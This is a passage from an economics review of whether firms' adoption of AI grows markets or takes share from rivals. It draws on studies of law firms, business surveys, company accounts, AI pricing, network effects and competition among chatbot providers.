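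The rising proportion of unsuccessful apps doesn't settle the matter either, because the number of successful apps may have increased. If 21 percent of 40,000 new apps reach an audience, 8,400 succeed. If the proportion falls to 14 percent but the number of new apps doubles, 11,200 succeed. With total use unchanged, more apps would then be competing for the same audience's attention.

Large firms may have an advantage in such a contest if customers already know their products or if the firms can spend more on marketing. But the study doesn't compare large software companies with small ones, so it provides no direct evidence that large firms took users from others.

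Demand can grow when output increases. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) examined an online market for images after an advanced image-generating AI was suddenly leaked. It found that average prices fell, orders and total revenue rose, and existing creators kept most of the market. Most of the growth came from cheap orders for personal use rather than expensive commercial ones, which suggests that lower prices brought in customers who would not have paid for an image before.

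Growth and displacement can also occur together. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an image marketplace before and after it allowed AI-generated pictures. According to Demirer and colleagues, the study found that supply increased greatly and crowded out existing sellers. The same technology can protect incumbents in one image market and displace them in another, so neither result reliably shows what will happen in software or retail.

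### Legal services: who gets the additional work?

In legal services, some additional work can come from people who previously did without a lawyer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* models these people separately from corporate clients. A person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, represent themselves or drop the claim. AI lowers the cost of drafting documents, which makes self-representation more attractive relative to both other options.

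For example, suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 80 percent of the time, while a person acting alone wins 40 percent of the time and spends $2,000 worth of effort on drafting. People will represent themselves in claims worth between $5,000 and $20,000. If AI halves the drafting cost, the range widens to between $2,500 and $22,500. The added claims below $5,000 are new activity, because people would otherwise have dropped them, while those above $20,000 replace work that lawyers would have done.

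In US federal courts, the share of non-prisoner civil cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. Since 2022, the share has risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases in the same districts, or by 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends.

Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, the number of cases in which all parties had lawyers rose by 21 percent, while the number of self-represented cases rose by 86 percent. Households' inflation-adjusted spending on legal services in 2025 was 12 percent above its earlier trend. This is consistent with market expansion, but spending had risen above the trend before ChatGPT appeared, and the totals can't show how many self-represented people would otherwise have hired a lawyer.

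### How a premium law firm can keep its hours and lose share

In the model, a premium law firm competes with a lower-priced challenger. Corporate clients allow AI on some matters and forbid it on others, for instance because a mistake would do too much damage. If the challenger improves its service, it takes work from the premium firm on the matters where clients allow AI.

The premium firm may respond by raising its price. The model assumes that clients who allow AI are more sensitive to price than those who forbid it, so when some of their work leaves, the firm has less to lose from charging more for the rest. If the firm doesn't use AI itself, its most profitable margin over cost is one divided by the average price sensitivity of its remaining work.

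Suppose a firm loses 0.3 percent of its work where clients allow AI, and 0.1 percent where they don't, for each extra dollar on its hourly rate. If the firm does equal amounts of both, the average loss is 0.2 percent and the most profitable margin is $500 an hour. If work where clients allow AI falls to a quarter of the total, the average loss drops to 0.15 percent and the most profitable margin rises to about $667. The firm then earns more on each hour while its share of the work falls.

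A premium firm can lose market share without billing fewer hours if the market grows. Suppose the firm has 30 of a market's 100 hours, then the market grows to 110 hours and the firm's share falls to 27.5 percent. The firm would bill 30.25 hours, and its competitors' hours would rise from 70 to 79.75. With its old share, it would have billed 33 hours. If AI caused the whole fall in share, competitors gained 2.75 hours at the firm's expense, even though its own hours rose.

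The model takes the total amount of outsourced corporate work as given, so AI affects only how firms divide that work and what they charge for it. The model therefore does not explain why the market would grow.

The US market showed a similar pattern in 2025. Revenue at the 100 highest-earning law firms rose by 13.0 percent, while billable hours at 50 of them rose by only 0.1 percent. Hours grew by 1.9 percent at large firms in general and by about 5 percent at midsize firms in the second half of the year. The highest-earning firms therefore appear to have lost share of hours.

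The largest law firms probably gained share in revenue, however, because their rates rose by about 9 percent. The paper's figures imply that, after adjustment for legal-service prices, their revenue grew by about 4.7 percent in 2025, compared with 2.6 percent for all law firms' revenue from business clients. The comparison is approximate, partly because the first figure includes offices outside the United States. Still, a study using hours and one using revenue could reach opposite conclusions about whether the largest firms were gaining on their rivals.

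It is unclear how much AI contributed. Corporate clients were moving routine work to cheaper firms long before generative AI, and the rise in average rates may partly reflect a change in the mix of work. In a sample of 41 firms, those with lower revenue per lawyer tended to rank higher for AI use, which the model would predict if those firms had more to gain from competing for price-sensitive clients. But the rankings come from a survey of junior lawyers and don't show whether any client changed firms because of AI. The paper's authors work for a company that produces tests of legal AI, although the figures on revenue and hours come from other sources.

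## What large firms report: surveys, accounts and pricing

An online marketplace can count every seller's orders, but no comparable record covers large firms in the rest of the economy. The most recent evidence on them comes from their survey answers and published accounts. These sources show which firms use AI, what executives think it has done and how profitable the firms are, but almost nothing about rivals' sales.

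### Which firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) averaged the results of six successive surveys, the last covering the two weeks to October 4, 2026.

| Number of employees | Share of businesses using AI |
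|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use varies little with size among businesses with fewer than about 50 employees, though the smallest use it slightly more than those just above them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment, because the largest businesses employ so many people.

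AI use among businesses of all sizes has kept rising, from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in late September 2026, according to Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The rate is now further above the level at which concentration peaks in the model by Firooz and colleagues. Businesses slightly underestimated the increase. In surveys from December to early May, between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

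Adoption rates depend heavily on what counts as adoption. Until November 2025, the Census question covered only AI used in producing goods or services, and about 12 percent of businesses with 250 or more employees reported using it. With the broader wording, about 30 percent did by February 2026. There may have been another break in comparability on October 19, when the questionnaire began calling the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a higher figure from payment records, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product or service as of September 2026. Those records cover customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider, who may not be typical.

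### The largest listed companies

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* covers companies that are often among the largest in their industries, which a business with 250 employees rarely is. It takes every paragraph mentioning AI from the annual reports these companies file with the US securities regulator, and uses a language model to grade each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). A grade of 4 means the company uses AI in production and expects a financial result from it.

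In 2025, 11 percent of the companies earned a 5 and another 10 percent earned a 4. Technology companies made up about two-thirds of those with a 5. Half of all technology companies earned a 5, compared with 4 percent of financial companies and 6 percent of the rest. Financial companies were the most likely to earn a 4, at 19 percent, compared with 12 percent of technology companies and 11 percent of the rest.

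Companies can't legally make materially false statements in these reports, which should limit exaggeration, but they can leave things out. Netflix's service relies on automated recommendations, yet it has a grade of 1 in every year from 2016 to 2025, as does Apple. The grades are probably more reliable for comparing industries than for comparing companies within an industry.

Sales records from an AI supplier avoid this problem but cover only one product. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, to the accounts of US listed companies. All five authors were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024, compared with $210 million for the median non-adopter. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to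 adopt than the others. Those in the top 5 percent were 9.8 points more likely, or 11.3 points when compared with companies in the same industry and year.

The true gaps are probably wider, because the data include only a random sample of adopters, to protect OpenAI's commercial secrets. But some "non-adopters" surely buy AI from another supplier. Among adopters, companies with more employees sent fewer messages per employee, so a large company that adopts doesn't necessarily use the product much.

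Companies with higher revenue per employee were also more likely to adopt AI the following year, even after adjusting for size and industry, so part of any lead that adopters show later would have existed before they adopted it.

### What executives think AI has done

Researchers can ask executives directly how much of a change came from AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) put such questions to nearly 750 financial executives at US firms between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The firms had a median of 118 employees and median revenue of $46 million. The researchers classified the 22 percent of firms with at least 500 employees as large.

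About 59 percent of the firms had invested in AI in 2025. On average, executives thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 percent that year, but their separate estimates of its effects on revenue and employment imply that revenue per worker rose only 0.6 percent. The corresponding forecasts for 2026 were 3.0 and 1.8 percent. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue gains are mostly delayed, since the gain executives perceived in 2025 is close to the revenue gain they forecast for 2026. Executives may also have overestimated the gain in output per worker.

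Large firms attributed about 1.0 percent in extra revenue to AI in 2025, and small firms about 0.5 percent. Both expected about 1.8 percent in 2026.

The researchers then examined which firms had gained. Executives had rated several motives for investing by importance. They rated efficient production, better decisions and labour productivity highest, and new products and reaching customers lower. The gains in revenue per worker followed a different order.

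| Motive rated very or extremely important | Extra gain in revenue per worker, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or improving products | +0.8 points | +1.2 points |
| Reaching or serving customers | +0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| More efficient production | −0.2 (not significant) | +1.0 points |
| Reducing labour costs | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Reducing other costs | −0.2 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |

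An extra 0.8 points is a lot when the average gain is 0.6 percent. This result is consistent with Babina and colleagues' finding that companies that invested in AI in the 2010s introduced more products and grew without becoming measurably more efficient. However, the link between the extra gain and reaching customers weakens when Baslandze and colleagues give larger firms more weight, so it probably comes mainly from smaller firms. Large firms were also keener than small ones to cut labour costs.

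Revenue per worker is also ambiguous because it rises both when a firm serves more customers with the same staff and when it raises its prices. A gain could therefore come from a larger market, a larger share or a higher margin.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger group of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia over almost the same months. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, more than 90 percent of the executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected sales per employee. On average, they predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent.

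On these forecasts, firms would take roughly half of the productivity gain as extra output and half as a smaller workforce. Executives at larger firms expected bigger productivity gains and bigger job cuts. The expected 0.8 percent increase in output over three years is small next to the growth gaps between AI investors and other companies in the studies of listed firms. However, those studies compared heavy investors with the rest, while the 0.8 percent figure is an average that includes firms with no plans to use AI.

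### Why no executive can tell growth from capture

Executives would use the phrase "reaching customers more effectively" for both expanding the market and taking share from competitors. A bank that uses AI to find small businesses in need of a loan may lend to a bakery that would otherwise have put off buying an oven, or to one that was about to borrow from another bank.

Many firms ask new customers where they came from, but the answers are a limited guide to how much of AI's gain is capture and how much is expansion. Suppose a hotel chain starts using AI in its marketing and gets 100 more bookings than the year before, 60 from guests who stayed with a rival last year and 40 from people who didn't travel. The chain might conclude that 60 percent of the increase was capture. But 20 of the rivals' former guests would have switched anyway because the chain had opened a hotel near the airport,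 and 15 of the new travellers had already decided to take a trip and would have stayed with a rival. AI therefore brought in 80 bookings, of which 55 were capture and 25 were expansion.

Nobody at the chain could work out those figures, and the guests may not know what they would otherwise have done. Executives at the rival hotels could not work them out either, because they see only a drop in bookings, which a wet summer could also explain.

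Averaging many executives' answers doesn't solve the problem. In the two-firm example at the start, the adopter sells ten more units in both case A (expansion) and case B (capture). If a survey asked executives how their own firm's use of AI had changed its sales, the adopter's executive would answer 10 percent in both cases. The executive of the rival, which has no AI, would answer zero in both, even though the rival lost a tenth of its sales in case B. The survey average would be 5 percent in both cases, but the market grew by 5 percent in case A and not at all in case B.

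This weakness applies most clearly to Baslandze and colleagues, who asked about the effects of the firm's own use of AI. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives what AI had done at their firms, so the answers could include losses to a rival's AI if the executive noticed them and knew the cause. If every firm forecast its losses as accurately as its gains, sales that firms took from each other would cancel out, and the expected 0.8 percent would be real growth in output. But firms that will lose customers to a competitor's AI seem unlikely to know it three years ahead.

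### Profit margins in company accounts

Company accounts provide audited figures rather than executives' impressions. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* relates each company's AI grade to its net profit margin (the share of revenue left after all expenses) from 2016 to 2025. It compares a company's margin at one grade with the same company's margin at another, adjusting for changes that affected all companies in a given year.

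Outside the technology sector, companies that were trying out AI in particular products or operations (grade 3) had margins 2.7 percentage points lower than when they reported no use. Companies with AI embedded across the business (grade 5) had margins 12.6 points higher. The paper describes this as a J-curve, in which a company first pays for data systems, integration and reorganisation and only benefits later. In the technology sector, margins were about 5 points higher at grade 5, with no clear dip at lower grades.

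The evidence for both halves of the J is weak. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached grade 5, so the 12.6-point estimate has a 95 percent range of roughly 4 to 21. The dip may be affected by one company at grade 3 that lost more than eight times its revenue in a single year, since a case like that can distort an average. Across the whole sample, the median margin rises without a dip, from 11 percent at grades 1 and 2 to 12 percent at grade 3, 13 percent at grade 4 and 15 percent at grade 5. Unlike the paper's estimates, these medians don't follow the same companies over time, but they suggest that a few extreme results may contribute to the J.

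The paper does not claim that AI caused the higher margins. Companies with rising profits can afford more AI, and those that expect to benefit most may adopt it most fully.

The paper doesn't report sales directly, but two other results allow a rough estimate. Outside technology, companies at grade 5 had about 22 percent more employees than companies at grade 1 and practically the same revenue per employee, so their revenue must also have been about 22 percent higher. These few companies therefore combined fast growth with wider margins, unlike the AI investors of the 2010s, whose margins stayed flat. The growth may have come from new demand, from rivals or from buying other companies, and the authors suspect that size leads to adoption more than adoption leads to size.

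### Companies that sell AI and companies that buy it

Apollo, a US investment firm, drew a much gloomier conclusion from similar accounts. Its *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, published in October 2026, argues that AI has brought no financial return to American companies outside technology. Torsten Slok, the firm's chief economist, compares the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies* puts margins at close to 30 percent for the seven and close to 10 percent for the rest.

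The trend matters more than the level, since the seven could have had high margins for reasons unrelated to AI. In June, *Still Waiting for AI to Trickle Down* (Slok, 2026) showed margins rising for the seven and flat for the others. In August, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) examined the other sectors individually. Margins in health care had halved since 2015, while margins in consumer staples had stayed near 6 percent.

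Apollo's result and the S&P 500 study conflict less than they appear to. If 19 of about 420 companies outside technology raised their margins by 12.6 points and the others' margins stayed the same, the average margin would rise by about 0.6 points, which would be hard to see on a chart of the whole group.

Flat margins also don't prove that AI has had no effect. If most firms have adopted it, competition may have forced them to pass the whole saving on to customers, as in the earlier model, leaving margins the same as if AI had saved nothing.

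The larger problem is that the comparison sets sellers of AI against firms that are mostly buyers. Nvidia makes the chips AI runs on, and Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rent out computing power. When a supermarket chain pays one of them for an AI service, the seller's revenue rises and the supermarket's costs rise by the same amount. The seller's growth shows that demand for AI has expanded, but not whether the supermarket will sell more groceries, or whose customers it will take if it does.

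Accounting rules can widen the gap further. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* points out that most companies buy AI through subscriptions and cloud services, which count as operating expenses and reduce profit immediately. The sellers' spending on data centres counts as capital spending, so its cost is spread over several years. Suppose a bank pays a cloud company $100 million for AI services, and the cloud company has spent $300 million on servers that it expects to last six years. The bank's profit falls by $100 million this year. The cloud company records $100 million in revenue and $50 million for wear on the servers, so its profit rises by $50 million before other costs, although it has spent $200 million more than it has received. Alphabet alone expected to make capital investments of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

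Some companies are also both sellers and buyers of AI. Meta uses AI mainly to choose what people see and to target the advertisements that bring in its revenue, so in this respect it is a user. Amazon rents computing power to other companies and also runs a shop, and the S&P 500 study moved it from retailing to technology. If AI helped Amazon's shop take customers from other retailers, that gain would be counted under technology in either comparison.

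### Employment at large and small adopters

Employment records can show whether firms of different sizes respond differently to AI. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, combined an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in the country. They estimated the 2021–2022 employment trend of each firm that first reported using AI in 2023. They then measured how far the firm's employment departed from that trend, relative to firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

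By late 2025, the adopters' employment was about 11 percent below trend. The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whose employment was about 15 percent below trend. Employment at larger adopters stayed on trend, although they moved staff from the occupations most exposed to AI into others. The smaller firms shrank by hiring less rather than dismissing people.

American executives expect nearly the opposite. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7 percent in 2026, while smaller firms expected a slight increase. In a Census Bureau survey conducted from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of US businesses said AI had not affected their total employment over the previous six months, and small and large firms gave similar answers (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

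The Danish evidence is stronger in one respect, because it records what firms did rather than what executives think or expect. A manager who decides not to replace a departing employee may not attribute that to AI. But firms chose whether to adopt AI, and Bonin and colleagues don't claim that it caused the slowdown. A difficult year might have led a small firm both to cut back on hiring and to try a chatbot. The difference between countries could also be real.

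As with robots, employment figures can't show whether large Danish adopters took business from small ones. A small accounting firm that prepares as many tax returns as before with 15 percent fewer people looks the same in the wage register as one that lost 15 percent of its clients to a bigger firm. About half of the Danish adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable, so large savings at all of them seem unlikely, but the wage records contain no sales data to check this.

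### Higher margins through better pricing

A company can also use AI to set prices. An airline or online shop that knows more about what each customer will pay can charge more to some, less to others, or both. This can raise profit without bringing in new customers.

Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Pricing*, identified companies that use AI to set prices from job advertisements that mention pricing and require AI skills. The share of pricing jobs that ask for AI skills has risen more than tenfold since 2010. Larger and more productive companies were more likely to adopt AI pricing, and adopters' sales, employment, assets and markups all grew faster than those of other companies. This finding is more specific than the industry-level link between AI hiring and markups because it concerns AI used to find the most profitable price. But companies chose whether to adopt AI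 pricing, so the differences in growth may have other causes.

AI may let large companies extract more money from the customers they already have, but better pricing can also serve people who were priced out. A company that must charge everyone the same price often sets it too high for some customers who would pay more than the product costs to make. If the company can recognise those customers, it can offer them a discount without giving it to everyone else.

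Either can happen, depending on what customers will pay. Suppose a software company spends $20 to serve each customer. It has 100 potential customers who would pay up to $100 and another 100 who would pay less, and AI lets it tell the two groups apart.

| | Second group would pay up to $70 | Second group would pay up to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable single price | $70 | $100 |
| Customers at the single price | 200 | 100 |
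| Customers with separate prices | 200 | 200 |
| Revenue | $14,000 → $17,000 | $10,000 → $15,000 |
| Profit before overheads | $10,000 → $13,000 | $8,000 → $11,000 |
| Average markup | 3.5 → 4.25 | 5 → 3.75 |

Profit rises by $3,000 in both columns. In the first, the company already served everyone, and the extra profit comes entirely from charging the first group $30 more. Revenue grows by 21 percent, although the number of sales doesn't change. In the second, the company keeps its price of $100 for the first group and adds 100 customers at $50, so it makes twice as many sales at a lower average markup.

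Sales and markups both grew faster at the companies Adams and colleagues studied, which resembles the first column more than the second. But these companies also hired faster, which a company that only charged its existing customers more would have little reason to do. A mixture of the two seems likely. Lower costs could produce the same combination, as in the earlier model of a large firm that passes on only part of its saving.

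The second column shows only market expansion because the example has no competitors. Adams and colleagues also model a monopolist, which uses AI to learn about demand. If the 100 customers who would pay $50 had been using a cheaper rival's software, the discount would have taken them from that rival, and all of the company's new sales would be capture. With competitors in the first column, some customers asked to pay $100 instead of $70 would leave for another supplier, so the company's revenue and markup could rise while its share of customers fell and its rivals grew.

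## Winner-take-all dynamics in technology markets

In the model where every firm eventually adopts AI, the first adopter's extra market share disappears once its rivals catch up. In winner-take-all markets, however, an early lead makes the next customer easier to win, so the lead keeps growing until one or a few firms have most of the sales. If AI creates leads of this kind, a large firm's gain in share could become permanent.

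A winner-take-all market may also be growing fast. If it expands from 1 million customers to 10 million while the leader's share rises from 40 to 80 percent, the leader goes from 400,000 customers to 8 million, and its rivals go from 600,000 to 2 million. The rivals have lost two-thirds of their market share but more than tripled their customers. How much business the leader took from them depends on how many customers they would have had otherwise.

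### High fixed costs and cheap copies

Software is expensive to write and cheap to copy. Suppose two firms each spend $10 million a year developing an accounting program that costs $1 per customer to deliver. The large firm has 1 million customers, so its average cost is $11 per customer. The small firm has 100,000, so its average cost is $101. If both charge $20, the large firm makes $9 million a year and the small one loses $8.1 million. The small firm may not close immediately, because each sale still brings in $19 more than it costs to deliver. But it can't keep paying for new versions, so its program falls behind and more customers leave.

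Cheap copying can also turn a small difference in quality into a much larger difference in sales. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why top performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. Clement (2002) explains in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* that Rosen's answer combines two conditions: a lesser performer is a poor substitute for a better one, and technology allows a few sellers to serve the whole market.

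Suppose listeners value an evening with one singer at $10 and with another at $9. If each sings in a hall with 500 seats, a town of 1,000 listeners fills both halls. If recordings cost nothing to copy and each listener wants only one, the better singer can charge just under $1 and sell to everyone, because the other can't win listeners back even by giving recordings away. That earns less than $1,000 in one town but nearly $1 million across a thousand towns. Some of those sales replace tickets to local singers (capture), and others go to people who would not have bought any music (expansion).

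Clement also describes a model by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine in which cheaper copying first raises every performer's earnings, then crowds out the least efficient performers as copying gets even cheaper.

A large firm gets less of an advantage from fixed costs when customers want different things. A program for dentists can survive alongside a general one if dentists will pay extra for it. The advantage is also small when each new customer is expensive to serve, as in a law firm that has to hire lawyers to take on more clients.

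### Network effects

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. If someone wants only one messaging app, and 60 of their friends use one app while 40 use another, they will probably choose the first. Their choice makes that app slightly more attractive to the next person, so its lead can grow even if the other app is better designed.

The lead matters much less if people use both apps (economists call this multihoming). Someone who uses both can reach all 100 friends, so the apps have to compete on quality. Network effects are also weaker if the apps can exchange messages, or if people care only about a small group, such as their colleagues, who can switch apps together.

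### Learning from customer data

A firm with more customers collects more data, which it can use to improve its product and attract still more customers. Hagiu and Wright (2020) model this feedback loop in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. They distinguish learning across users from learning about one user. Google Maps uses data from all its drivers to predict traffic for everyone, while a Nest thermostat mainly learns the preferences of its own household.

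In the model, firms can sell below cost to attract customers whose data will make the product better later. The firm with the most data today doesn't always win. For example, an incumbent that has already learned all it can from its data may lose to an entrant with the same costs whose product improves with each year of sales.

| Per customer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
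| Value of the incumbent's product | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| Value of the entrant's product | $8 | $11 | $14 |
| Entrant's profit if the incumbent sells at cost | −$4 | −$1 | +$2 |

If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the entrant's early losses are worth $4.90 today and its later profits $16.20, so it undercuts the incumbent and takes the market. If its product could never be worth more than $12, the entrant would not recover its losses and the incumbent would keep the market, even though the entrant needs only two years of sales to match it. An entrant therefore needs both a better way of learning from data and investors willing to cover its losses.

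In *Is knowledge power?*, an article for a general audience, Hagiu and Wright give further reasons why a lead in data may not last. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits quickly, so more data add little, and the thermostat maker Nest now faces strong competition. Rivals can also copy a visible feature without the data that inspired it, or find substitute data. One Japanese start-up used 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage to train software to spot shoplifters, but other start-ups can obtain similar footage fairly easily.

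Additional data can remain valuable even as it improves accuracy by smaller amounts. A driver-assistance system might reach 90 percent accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data and need far more to reach 99.99 percent. The last few points are worth the most because they involve rare situations that can kill people.

What a product learns about one user gives that user a reason to stay, but it doesn't help the firm attract new users. A firm is in the strongest position when its product also uses what it learns from each user to improve the product for others. Customers then have a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose, since they will find it harder to leave later and will benefit from other people's data in the meantime. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits in this way, even though trying a competitor is free. But in a later article, *Data-enabled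 learning*, they argue that data-based network effects are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

### Switching costs

A business may keep years of records in its accounting program. If moving them costs $120 in staff time and a rival program is $50 a year cheaper, switching saves money only if the business expects to use the new program for more than about two and a half years. The current supplier can therefore charge somewhat more than its rival without losing the customer.

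Switching costs protect a leader less in a fast-growing market. If the number of customers doubles in a year, half of the customers at year's end are new and have no records to move. A rival with a better product could catch up without persuading anyone to switch. Rivals can also pay to move existing customers' records, and common file formats make this cheaper.

### Chatbot subscribers often leave

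The market for AI has several features that could produce a single winner. Models are expensive to develop, ChatGPT had a large early lead, and its users generate data that could help improve it. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly the leading companies hold their customers in *Competition in Generative AI*. They identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in card records covering 174 million US consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026.

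In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid at least one of the four companies, and 2.4 percent paid OpenAI. About five in six paying consumers were therefore OpenAI customers. That share alone did not mean OpenAI had already won, because customers came and went quickly. Only 20 to 45 percent of paying customers, depending on the company, were still subscribers a year later.

凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that OpenAI had the highest retention, at about 45 percent, compared with nearly 70 percent for Netflix and Spotify. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the proportion of users who switched to it or renewed rose by about 25 percent that month.

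Subscribers were also very sensitive to price. The estimated elasticity is about 4.6, so a company that raised its price by 1 percent would lose roughly 4.6 percent of its subscribers. By the markup formula used earlier, the company would maximise its current profit by charging about 1.28 times the cost of serving another subscriber. On a $20 plan, that leaves about $4.35 a month per subscriber towards the cost of developing models. Companies trying to grow might charge less.

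Egan and colleagues also examined why some people pay for more than one AI service. Someone who subscribes to both ChatGPT and Claude might value AI highly, or might find that each service makes the other more useful. Following the same people over time helped separate these explanations. They found that people differed widely in how much they valued AI in general but had much weaker preferences for particular companies.

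Multihoming, or subscribing to more than one service, was common but had declined. Egan and colleagues see the decline as a sign that the services have become closer substitutes, because a second subscription adds little when the first can do nearly everything. Less multihoming can make it easier for a leader to extend its lead, but customers who pay for only one service can still switch to another the next month. The researchers expect this competition to limit prices unless one company develops a model whose quality the others can't match.

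Low retention doesn't show how many customers switched to a rival, because some may have gone back to a free version. It may also partly reflect people who subscribed briefly to try the service. YipitData, a market-research company, followed people who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4 percent of those who paid only for ChatGPT were still active subscribers, compared with 72.5 percent of those who also paid for Claude. Established customers appear more loyal than new ones. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* similarly reports, based on PNC Bank data, that subscriptions were becoming "stickier".

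Some of the subscribers that Netflix and Spotify keep may have forgotten to cancel, so high retention isn't always a sign of loyalty. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) found that cancellations jump when a customer's payment card is replaced and the customer has to renew actively.

### Growth and switching at the same time

The leading chatbots can compete for customers while the market expands. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What is Generative AI Worth?* that 98 million US adults used chatbots in 2025 and 115 million in 2026. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper summarised by the Robert H. Smith School of Business, examined worldwide app-store data for seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that major product launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little evidence that the leading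 assistants took users from one another.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the card records. People can download a second free app and keep the first, but many will pay for only one. A new model could therefore bring more people to chatbots and move paying subscribers between companies. The timing doesn't prove that launches caused the growth, since companies may release products when interest in AI is already rising.

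Consumer subscriptions are also a poor guide to sales to businesses. Egan and colleagues excluded business contracts, but consumers account for only about 20 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The share of OpenAI's revenue from consumer subscriptions fell from about 75 percent in 2024 to 60 percent at the beginning of 2026. A consumer can switch just by opening another account, while a company that has built a model into its own software may have to test and rewrite that software first.

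Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the leading models changed frequently and a growing share of firms used more than one model, but most firms still concentrated their use on a single model. Those firms may be locked in, or they may have tried several models and kept the one they liked best.

### Many model developers, few suppliers of chips

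Competition between model developers has increased. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, counts the developers with models on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best available performance at each price. If one model scores 90 and costs $10, and another scores 70 and costs $1, both are on the frontier. A third model that scores 65 and costs $2 is not, because the second is better and cheaper.

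The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. The total number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent.

These figures are strong evidence that an early lead in models has not yet shut out competitors, but weaker evidence about which firms make the sales, because a developer can reach the frontier with a cheap model that few people use. The OECD also notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain.

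Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, had warned in 2024 that one company might dominate AI models. Two years later they concluded that models had become much more competitive than they expected, partly because of capable models that anyone can download. They found less competition in the chips and computing power that developers need:

- Nvidia had between 80 and 92 percent of the market for AI chips, depending on the segment. Developers who want to leave it often have to rework programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips.
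- Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 30, 20 and 13 percent of the worldwide market for cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025.

On these figures, chips are far more concentrated than cloud services. The largest chip company's 80 percent share alone gives an HHI of 6,400, while the three cloud companies' shares give 1,469, and smaller cloud companies would add somewhat to that. But the index doesn't measure all of the cloud companies' advantages. For example, they can sell their own AI models together with computing power and office software, which makes it harder for customers to use a competitor's model.

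High costs could still reduce the number of model developers, because some companies at today's frontier may not be able to afford to develop the next generation of models. According to the OECD, the five largest US technology companies made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, and forecasts put the 2026 figure at $660 billion. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes fierce competition between developers but finds economies of scale and scope that could lead to greater concentration.

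Personalisation could also make customers less willing to leave. Küsters and Kullas point out that users can't transfer the context they have built up with one chatbot to another provider. In Hagiu and Wright's model, this kind of learning about one user creates switching costs. The card records end in April 2026, so they would not show any lock-in that developed later.

### Can proprietary data give AI users a lasting lead?

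Nvidia's position is weak evidence of whether a large bank or supermarket chain can use AI to keep a growing share of its own market. To do so, it would need something its competitors can't buy, most likely data from its own business.

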